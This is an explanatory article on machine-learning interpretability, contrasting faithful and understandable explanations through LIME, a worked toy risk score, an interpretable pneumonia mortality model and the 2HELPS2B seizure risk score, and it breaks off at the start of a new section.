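# Model-centric and human-centric interpretability: when an explanation is both faithful to a model and understandable to people

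## The two aims, and what "faithful" and "understandable" mean

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research concerned with describing how trained models work in terms people can follow. A machine-learning model is a program that takes in input variables, such as a patient's age or a blood value, and returns an output, such as a probability of disease. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters, by fitting them to past data. A simple model may have five parameters, but a large neural network can have billions, too many for anyone to tell from the numbers why one patient got a high score and another a low one.

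Researchers therefore work with simplified descriptions of a model, called accounts. An account may be a formula, a smaller model, a heat map laid over an X-ray or a list of reasons in English. Many accounts consist of attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Others describe learned features, which are patterns inside a trained model that researchers isolate and try to name. An example is a set of units that becomes active whenever a scan contains a metal implant.

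Interpretability research has two aims. Model-centric interpretability aims for explanations that correctly describe what the model computes. Human-centric interpretability aims for explanations that particular people can understand, and researchers judge these by whether they help those people do something better, such as catch a wrong diagnosis. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a common definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms" to a human. The definition doesn't specify how accurate the explanation must be.

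Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a model needs an explanation when nobody can fully specify its goal in advance. For example, a clinical system may be very good at choosing drugs that should lower cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep taking them. Nobody can list every way such a system might fail, so someone has to look at how it reaches its outputs and judge whether that makes sense. Their example of a task that needs no explanation is sorting mail by postal code, which people let machines do because errors do little harm or because long use has shown how well it works.

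### Three relations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its outputs. Understandability is the degree to which a stated audience can follow the explanation and use it correctly, and showing this requires testing that audience. Truth here concerns the model's relation to the world, and depends on whether the patterns the model relies on hold there.

An experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, shows how the three can differ. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier returned "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students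 who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with the image patches that had counted most towards each prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanation in this experiment was faithful, since the patches showed the snow, and the students understood it, even though the model was wrong about wolves. A user should want both qualities in an explanation of a bad model. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *XALIGN* that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model. However, every student saw the patches on the second viewing, so some of the change may come from looking twice. Snow in a photograph is also easier to recognise as a flaw, once someone points to it, than a mistake in how a model weighs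 forty blood values.

A model can perform well and still be wrong about the world. Researchers often report a medical model's performance as AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A wolf detector that relied on snow would reach an AUROC of 1 on any test set in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. The later version of computer scientist Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* has a similar example. If the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, a classifier can learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on images held back for testing.

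Readers also confuse the model with the world when they treat an attribution as a cause. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan model that gives weight to age although age does not predict default. The model uses age to subtract age-related noise from other variables that do predict default. Statisticians call a variable used this way a suppressor variable. An attribution method that marks age as important describes the model correctly, but a bank officer would be wrong to conclude that age makes people default.

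### Faithful and convincing

An account can also persuade without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an account seems to its reader. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations that attaches similar ones to a model's outputs. These will sound reasonable because the generator learned from reasonable explanations, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful account may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasons.

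An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users come to rely on the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

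They draw two rules from this for anyone testing faithfulness. Testers should not ask people to rate the quality of the accounts, because a person who could see whether an account matched the model would not need the account. Testers also should not compare accounts with the reasons a person would have given. A model is sometimes wrong, or right for strange reasons, and a faithful account must then report reasons that no sensible person would give.

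Testers can intervene by changing an input, or an internal part of a model, to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a heat map marks five words as decisive, a researcher can delete them and run the model again. If it marks the rest of the text as irrelevant, the researcher can delete the rest and check that the output stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out a weakness in these deletion tests. A heat map gives each part of the input its own score, as if the parts contributed independently, but in many models they do not.

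They also object to treating faithfulness as binary. Any explanation simpler than its model loses something, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. The useful questions are how far we can rely on an explanation, for which model and task, and over which inputs.

### Readable models and accounts added afterwards

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two approaches to interpretability. One is transparency, where people can see how the model itself works. The other is post-hoc explanation, where someone extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

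Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will converge to a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these levels, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. A transparent model serves as its own explanation. For explanations in general, simulatability is a person's ability to work out the model's output from the explanation alone.

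A model isn't automatically understandable because of the family it belongs to. Lipton notes that a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with thousands of variables may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because the people at highest risk are often the ones who get vaccinated.

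The field is divided over which of the two routes to take. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe two camps. One, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, thinks only models designed to be explained can be explained. The other thinks opaque models can be explained too, though such explanations are hard to get right. Both camps appeal to faithfulness, but designing a model to be readable does not guarantee it. Researchers once treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that set how much each word's representation counts, as a ready-made explanation. But as Madsen and colleagues explain, earlier layers have often already mixed the words together, so a high weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the word there was important.

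The best-known post-hoc method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues and used to produce the patches in the wolf experiment. LIME explains one prediction at a time by building a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a more complex one. Suppose a model has returned "flu" for a patient. LIME makes many copies of the record with some of the symptoms removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The doctor sees a list in which sneezing and headache might count towards flu and the absence of fatigue against it. For pictures, LIME greys out patches instead of removing symptoms.

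Formally, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the measure of closeness, L is the error g makes in reproducing f's outputs near the case in question, and Ω is the complexity of g, such as the number of variables it uses or the depth of a tree. The whole trade-off between the two aims is in that line: adding detail to g lowers L and raises Ω. Both terms are stand-ins, though. L compares outputs and contains nothing about the inner workings of f, while Ω counts terms and contains nothing about any actual reader. Ribeiro and colleagues say plainly that an account can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

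Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) describe the same trade-off differently in *What is Interpretability?*, a philosophical paper about medical AI. They argue that a complex model is as explainable as a simple one, because its full calculation explains its output however long that calculation is, but that complexity makes the explanation harder to understand. They define interpretation as the step from one explanation to another that people understand more easily. LIME can be seen as taking this step, which is risky because it may change the explanation's content. Such a change need not make the explanation useless, since scientists often simplify on purpose, a practice philosophers call idealisation, and learn true things that way.

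### A score small enough to check

A made-up risk score shows how much a simplification can lose. Let a and b be two findings, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the model be

f = 2a + b + 3ab

The last term adds 3 points only when both findings are present. If all four combinations are equally common, the outputs average 2.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 20.75. R² measures the share of the variation in the model's outputs that an account reproduces, and 1 means all of it.

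| a | b | Model | Best account using a alone | Best additive account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5.25 |
| R² | | 1 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The account that uses only a has squared errors that total 8.5, so its R² is 1 − 8.5/20.75, or 0.59. The best additive account, 3.5a + 2.5b − 0.75, gives each finding a fixed number of points. Its squared errors total 2.25, so its R² is 0.89. The full formula has an R² of 1.

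The additive account has an R² of 0.89 and is good for ranking patients, because it puts the four combinations in the right order. But it gives a patient with neither finding a score below zero, which the model never does. It also leaves out the most important clinical fact in the formula, that b adds 1 point by itself and 4 points when a is present. A doctor who wants to know how much the appearance of b matters would get 2.5 points for every patient, which is too high when a is absent and too low when a is present.

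LIME's objective can be applied to the same numbers if all four combinations count as equally close, L is the squared error, and Ω adds a fixed penalty for each term in the account. The full formula minimizes the objective when the penalty is below 2.25, the additive account does between 2.25 and 6.25, and the account using a alone does between 6.25 and 12.25. LIME as usually run considers only additive accounts, so the full formula would not be an option. The account the reader gets therefore depends on a penalty that somebody chose, and the mathematics doesn't determine which penalty suits a nurse or a statistician.

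Suppose the model stays the same, but a and b always occur together in the data, as two signs of one disease might, so every recorded patient has both findings or neither. The model gives 6 to the patients with both and 0 to the others. One researcher proposes that only a matters, with the account 6a, and another proposes that only b matters, with the account 6b. Both accounts reproduce every recorded output, so both have an R² of 1. For a new patient with a but not b, the first account predicts 6 and the second predicts 0, while the model gives 2.

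Output fidelity is how closely an account reproduces the model's outputs on given data. Accounts 6a and 6b both make the same predictions as the real formula on these records, yet they contradict each other and are both wrong. Perfect output fidelity on observed data therefore does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness implicitly relies on the opposite idea, the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

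Both accounts fail when we intervene on the inputs by setting a to 1 and b to 0. LIME would run this kind of test routinely because it works by removing parts of an input, which is a real advantage over fitting a surrogate to the records alone. However, altered inputs may describe patients who do not exist, and the model's behaviour on them may not matter to anyone. Even an account that matches the model on every possible input may not describe how the model computes its output. A programmer could store the four outputs in a table and look them up without multiplying. The table would give the same outputs as the formula but compute them differently, so testing a claim about the mechanism also requires interventions inside the model.

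### Testing the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers see whether the diagnoses improve. This is slow and expensive, but it comes closest to the purpose of human-centric work. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of terms in a formula. LIME's Ω is a proxy of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate when someone has already shown with human subjects that the proxy corresponds to what people can follow.

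When a study tests explanations with simple tasks, the choice of task determines what the study can show. If people choose the better of two explanations, the study measures plausibility. In forward simulation, people use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Counterfactual simulation is harder because people must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

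The risk score example shows how to interpret the results of a simulation test. Suppose a reader uses the additive account to predict the score for a patient with a but not b. If the reader answers 2.75, they have understood the account, but the answer is wrong because the model gives 2. If the reader answers 6, they may have made a mistake, or the account may have been presented poorly. A study that records only whether people's answers match the model's can't distinguish an unfaithful account from a misunderstood one. Comparing each answer with both the account's prediction and the model's would separate the two.

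In a human-grounded test by Ribeiro and colleagues, even rough explanations helped people spot a seriously flawed model. The test used two classifiers that sorted internet posts into Christian and atheist. One was trained on the raw posts and scored 94.0 percent on held-back posts from the same collection, partly by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". The other was trained on a cleaned version and scored 88.6 percent. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3 percent and the second 69.0 percent. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, saw the words that counted most in a few documents and usually chose correctly when asked which classifier would do better in the real world. LIME's explanations helped most, but those from a cruder method also worked well, even though that method had missed many of the variables a decision tree used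 in a separate test.

Understandability also depends on the audience, so its definition has to name one. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three specialists to try a display that shows rules beside attribution scores for the same model. The participant without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules to the scores. Three people are too few to measure the effect, but the difficulty is plausible, and a test on machine-learning researchers would not have revealed it.

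### Two positions from 2026

One response to the conflict between the two aims is to stop requiring a single account to serve both, as Afroogh and colleagues argued in February 2026. In the paradox they describe, deep accounts are faithful but overwhelm most users, while superficial ones are easy to follow but misrepresent the model. They would leave the analysis of models to developers, who use it to find faults and improve performance, and drop the claim that it explains anything about disease or credit. For everyone else, they propose systems designed for particular groups of users. Experts would test the outputs, and professionals would pass on verified results in a form that suits a child or a patient. They say medicine already works this way, since doctors have prescribed acetaminophen for decades based on trials, although its mechanism is still partly unknown.

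Much of this is right. A developer looking for a bug and a patient deciding on an operation need different explanations, and the warning against reading a model's attributions as facts about the world applies to both. The formal argument against surrogates is weaker. Afroogh and colleagues reason that if a surrogate matches the model completely, the model was readable after all and needed no surrogate. If the match is incomplete, they argue, a third model must explain how the two relate, then a fourth, and so on. In the risk score example, the additive account is off by exactly 0.75 in every case, so the match is incomplete, but anyone can report that error alongside the account without building a third model. And if researchers recover the full formula of a model that nobody could read before, they have achieved their aim, even if people then call the model readable.

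Verification can also miss problems. The classifier of internet posts would have passed a check on held-back data with 94 percent accuracy. A check on outside web pages would have revealed the problem, but someone would first have had to think of collecting those pages, whereas the word lists gave non-experts a reason to be suspicious without any new data. A doctor also cannot use a certificate of average performance to decide whether to overrule the output for a particular patient.

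*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) takes the users' perspective and describes a dilemma in which an explanation either is true to the model but means nothing to the people who need it, or makes sense to them but has an uncertain connection to the model. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then instructed ChatGPT 5.0 to classify reviews and give the kinds of reasons the interviewees had used, such as a contradictory story or empty praise. They then had 166 online shoppers compare these written reasons with a display that highlighted individual words. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written reasons, the averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust.

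The shoppers' preference is clear, and their complaint is fair, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary and shoppers learn little from a highlighted word. But the study measured only how the accounts seemed to people, which in the terms above is evidence of plausibility. Ratings of understandability and satisfaction correlated at 0.99, which suggests that the shoppers were expressing one overall liking, and no task checked whether they could use either account correctly. The paper states that its instructions to ChatGPT were not meant to reproduce the classifier's logic. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the shoppers were comparing accounts of two models.

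Naveed and colleagues propose that an account should have "model-fit", so that people can check it against what the system did, and "world-fit", so that it connects the decision to evidence people can recognise and dispute. Researchers would test both. The paper acknowledges that it did not test faithfulness, but the proposal seems right, and it makes the dilemma less absolute than the paper suggests. The full formula for the risk score is faithful, and a nurse could learn it in a minute because it is short and uses quantities, a and b, that nurses already understand. Large models usually lack one or both of those advantages. Researchers need to determine case by case how far they can make up for that, by applying the model-side and user-side tests to the same account of the same model.

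## Pneumonia and seizure risk: models that are their own explanation

If people can read a model directly, they don't need a separate explanation that might not match it. Hospital researchers have still had to consider whether users understand such a model and whether it predicts as well as an opaque one would.

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients, because a different program, which learns if-then rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

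The rule was correct for the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers knew several ways to repair this fault, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they worried more about faults they could not see. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might rate them as safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression.

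In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of these datasets two decades later with a model they hoped would be both accurate and readable.

### Curves that add up

They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns points to every value of one input variable, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that assigns extra points to combinations of values of two variables. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no heat maps.

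The made-up score 2a + b + 3ab also has this form, with points instead of log odds. Its curve for a adds 1.75 points if a is present and subtracts 1.75 if it is absent, and its curve for b adds or subtracts 1.25 in the same way. Its map adds 0.75 when a and b are both present or both absent and subtracts 0.75 otherwise, which corrects the error the best additive account made in every case. With a baseline of 2.25, these terms reproduce all four outputs.

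The training program learns the curves first. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, which split the range of a single variable into a few intervals and assign a number to each. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The program repeats this process on 100 random resamples of the patients, averages the results, and uses the spread between resamples for error bars. It then searches for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error, ranks them, and uses cross-validation to choose how many to keep. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms when added to the 46 single variables.

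A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the corresponding points on the vertical axis. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so points above zero raise the risk and points below lower it. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old has a risk of about 8 percent and an 86-year-old about 14 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the 86-year-old's risk to about 30 percent.

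The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also built a much larger model, with data on 195,901 patients, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
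| Additive, with pair maps | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque models that combine many decision trees. The additive model with pair maps beat both on pneumonia and tied with the better of the two on readmission. The comparison includes no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

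### The asthma term

The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time anyone who looked at the asthma graph could see it, because patients with asthma received negative points. Caruana and colleagues write that a developer can delete the term, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma adds points. Since each term averages zero across the training patients, deleting one doesn't change their average score.

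Caruana and colleagues knew about asthma before they started, so finding it again is weak evidence that readers would spot such a fault unprompted. Other graphs provide better evidence. They showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and when they checked the data, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The database apparently used zero both for rates in that range, which were considered normal, and for rates nobody had measured. But the people reading these graphs had built the model, and they did not test whether other doctors could read the graphs or recognize which ones showed faults.

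The asthma graph also shows why a high AUROC was misleading. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma as protective would do well on them, and a repaired model would probably do slightly worse. The hospital wanted to know what happens to people with asthma who are sent home, but the records held almost no such cases. For the same reason, an expert who redraws the asthma term cannot use the data to decide how many points to give it.

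### Six findings and a sum

Patients with severe brain injuries or infections can have seizures with no outward sign, which doctors detect by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals want to know who needs it and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, produced a score for this from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. About one recording in eight contained a seizure. They named the score 2HELPS2B, as a mnemonic for its six findings:

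| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |

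A doctor adds the points and looks up the risk. The published risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by 2.7. For example, a patient has 3 points and a 50 percent risk if they had a seizure last year and their recording contains isolated spikes, along with periodic discharges on the left side about once a second. If the discharges speed up to more than two a second, the score rises to 4 and the risk to 73 percent.

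It may look like a rule of thumb, but an optimisation method called RiskSLIM chose both the findings and the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, define the problem as finding the points λ that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ · (number of findings used)

where sᵢ is patient i's total, including a constant (−3 in 2HELPS2B), and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first part is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A total of 2 costs 0.13 if the patient has a seizure and 2.13 if the patient does not. A model does well on this measure only if its probabilities are about right, and good ranking alone is not enough. The second part charges C₀ for every finding the score uses. The points must also be whole numbers within a set range, which for 2HELPS2B was −10 to 10, and the score could use six findings at most.

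This objective resembles LIME's, except that its loss measures disagreement with what happened to patients rather than with another model. Because the score doesn't approximate another model, there is none it could be unfaithful to.

Whole numbers make the problem hard because a computer cannot reach the best values by small adjustments. The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can remove useful findings with small weights and distort the probabilities. RiskSLIM instead divides the possible scores into regions and calculates how low the loss could be in each one. It discards any region that cannot contain a better score than the best found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no other score within the limits has a lower objective value. Clinicians who are unhappy with the result then know that the cause is their limits rather than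 the algorithm.

The seizure team could therefore measure how much performance they lost by keeping the score short. Under the same limits, a conventional rounded model ranked patients about as well as 2HELPS2B (AUROC 0.821 against 0.819), but its predicted risks were off by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 for 2HELPS2B. A logistic regression with fractional coefficients and no limit on the number of variables used 21 of them and reached an AUROC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0 points. The short score's AUROC is 0.018 lower, which means it ranks about 18 fewer pairs correctly in every thousand pairs of a patient with a seizure and one without.

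### How the score held up

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUROC was 0.804. The calibration error was 4.0 points, below the 5 the researchers had set as their limit, although the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2. The share of patients with seizures at each score was:

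| Score | Stated risk | 2017 patients | 2020 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% |

(The last figure for 2020 includes higher scores.) This is a good result, since 22 percent of the new patients had seizures, well above the share in the original data. However, the score understates the risk for patients with 2 points in both groups, and in 2017 the confidence interval was 31 to 37 percent, above the stated 27 percent. The new study relied on past medical records and counted any finding they did not mention as absent. Several of its researchers had helped to develop the score.

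The 2020 team used the score to decide how long to record a patient's EEG. About 3 percent of patients who scored 0 after the first hour had a seizure within 72 hours, so an hour was enough for them. The team recommended 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for anything higher. In another test, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (2020) reported an AUROC of 0.81 for the score and 0.65 for clinical factors without the EEG.

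Hospitals have continued to try the score in new settings. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 670 routine recordings. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (December 2025) describes a Texas hospital system that added the score to its EEG reports. Most doctors at the system's two community hospitals were not epilepsy specialists, and some low-risk patients had been monitored for too long. The staff found that the score helped EEG readers tell the treating doctors how high the risk was and how long to record.

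### What a reader can keep in mind

Each model is an exact explanation of its own predictions. A patient's pneumonia risk is the sum of the points on the graphs, and a patient's seizure risk follows from the six findings. A doctor can memorise 2HELPS2B and work it out at the bedside, but nobody can keep the pneumonia model's 46 curves and 10 maps in mind at once. The readmission model is larger still, with more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk. One of these patients, with a predicted risk of 93 percent, had been admitted 40 times. Such a list is useful to a doctor and each number on it is exact, but six terms out of thousands are again a simplified account of the model.

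Even an exact curve can mislead someone who reads it alone. The curve for b in the made-up score has the same fault as the additive account. A reader has to combine the curve with the map to find out what b adds for a particular patient.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps have become too complicated. Modern training methods produce irregular contours and sharp local bumps that a practitioner cannot check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative allows each map only one smooth hill or valley. On a diabetes dataset, a model with 15 of these maps had an AUROC of 0.824, close to the 0.831 of a standard additive model with pair maps, but ordinary logistic regression did just as well, at 0.825. On bicycle rentals, where the variables interact strongly, the error of Koike's model was a third higher than that of the standard model.

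A short score has drawbacks, partly because someone still has to work out its inputs. To award the point for any pattern faster than 2 per second, someone may have to check many patterns, and the people who coded the original recordings had to pass an examination first. An intensive-care doctor who can't recognise a periodic discharge can use a score of 3 from a report but can't check it. The seizure team's clinicians later asked for a version that was easier to use, with at most four variables and limits on which ones could appear together. According to Ustun and Rudin, the best possible score of that kind had an AUROC of 0.801, while rounding methods reached only about 0.75.

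Short scores are also worse at revealing faults in the data. A six-term pneumonia score might have left asthma out, and nobody would have learned that the records were misleading. RiskSLIM lets clinicians rule out certain results in advance, such as a score in which an earlier seizure lowers the predicted risk of another. A similar rule could have stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk of death, but someone would have had to think of asthma beforehand, and the rule would have hidden the evidence that the records were misleading. The long model is therefore more useful to developers looking for faults in their data, although the short one is better for doctors at the bedside.

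### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop 2HELPS2B, thinks models like these should replace opaque ones wherever a decision deeply affects someone's life. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) starts from much the same dilemma as Afroogh and colleagues. An explanation added afterwards either matches the model completely, so that nobody needs the original model, or is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and users who cannot tell which person have no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

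Rudin adds that even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs can explain them wrongly. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation, that the model expects a man to be rearrested because he is black, would be false. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use. They fitted a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too.

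Another practical reason to prefer simpler models is that they leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with about 6 percent of 2HELPS2B scores. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin's proposed rule would ban opaque models from such decisions unless the people deploying them can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

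The point about race is right, and it shows the same gap between output fidelity and faithfulness as accounts 6a and 6b. The dilemma is less convincing. Anyone who has both the model and the surrogate can run them on a particular person's data and see whether they agree, so users need not wonder which tenth of the outputs is wrong. An explanation can also be completely true without describing the whole model. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and that many judges may not know this. A one-sentence explanation telling them so would be faithful and useful.

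The dilemma also applies to some readable models. Most doctors won't go through 56 terms for each patient, so they will remember something like "age, fever and low blood pressure are bad". That summary is a surrogate, and nobody has measured how well it matches the model. A readable model removes the need for a separate explanation only if it is short enough for people to use in full.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

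Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data tables with meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. Reading the results let the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms would have.

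Recent work mostly supports this for tables. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network, designed to be interpretable, that matched every opaque baseline on two datasets and came slightly behind two tree-based models on a third. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) counts additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. But Koike's bicycle data show that simple shapes can greatly reduce accuracy even on tables.

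Interpretable models are harder to build for images, sound and long sequences, where deep networks generally do best if data are plentiful. Rudin accepts that these networks have brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. An EEG is a long sequence of voltages, but trained specialists find the spikes and periodic discharges in it, and 2HELPS2B adds up their findings instead of using the voltages directly. A short sum can therefore work once people have turned a recording into a few meaningful variables. A single pixel or voltage is not meaningful in this way, and for many problems nobody knows which variables to look for.

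In medicine, the dispute is also about ethics. The ethicist Alex John London argues that choosing less accurate models puts patients at risk, and that without assurance of some benefit in return, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He makes the same comparison with aspirin that Afroogh and colleagues make with acetaminophen, and thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it well. Doctors may ignore a model they can't understand or misread its output, so a less accurate model that they understand could lead to better care.

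London's comparison with aspirin depends on trials, in which researchers give patients a drug and see what happens to them. The AUROC of the pneumonia networks came instead from patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. A trial could have exposed the asthma problem, but it might have harmed people first, whereas researchers could see the problem in the graph without putting anyone at risk. But Hatherley and colleagues argue mainly from what doctors may prefer and how they may react, and neither the pneumonia nor the seizure studies compared patients' health under a readable model and an opaque one. London has the better case when an opaque model is much more accurate and has done well in a trial, but being able to check the model is probably worth more when the difference is as small as 0.018 of AUROC and there has been no trial.

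### Equally good models with different explanations

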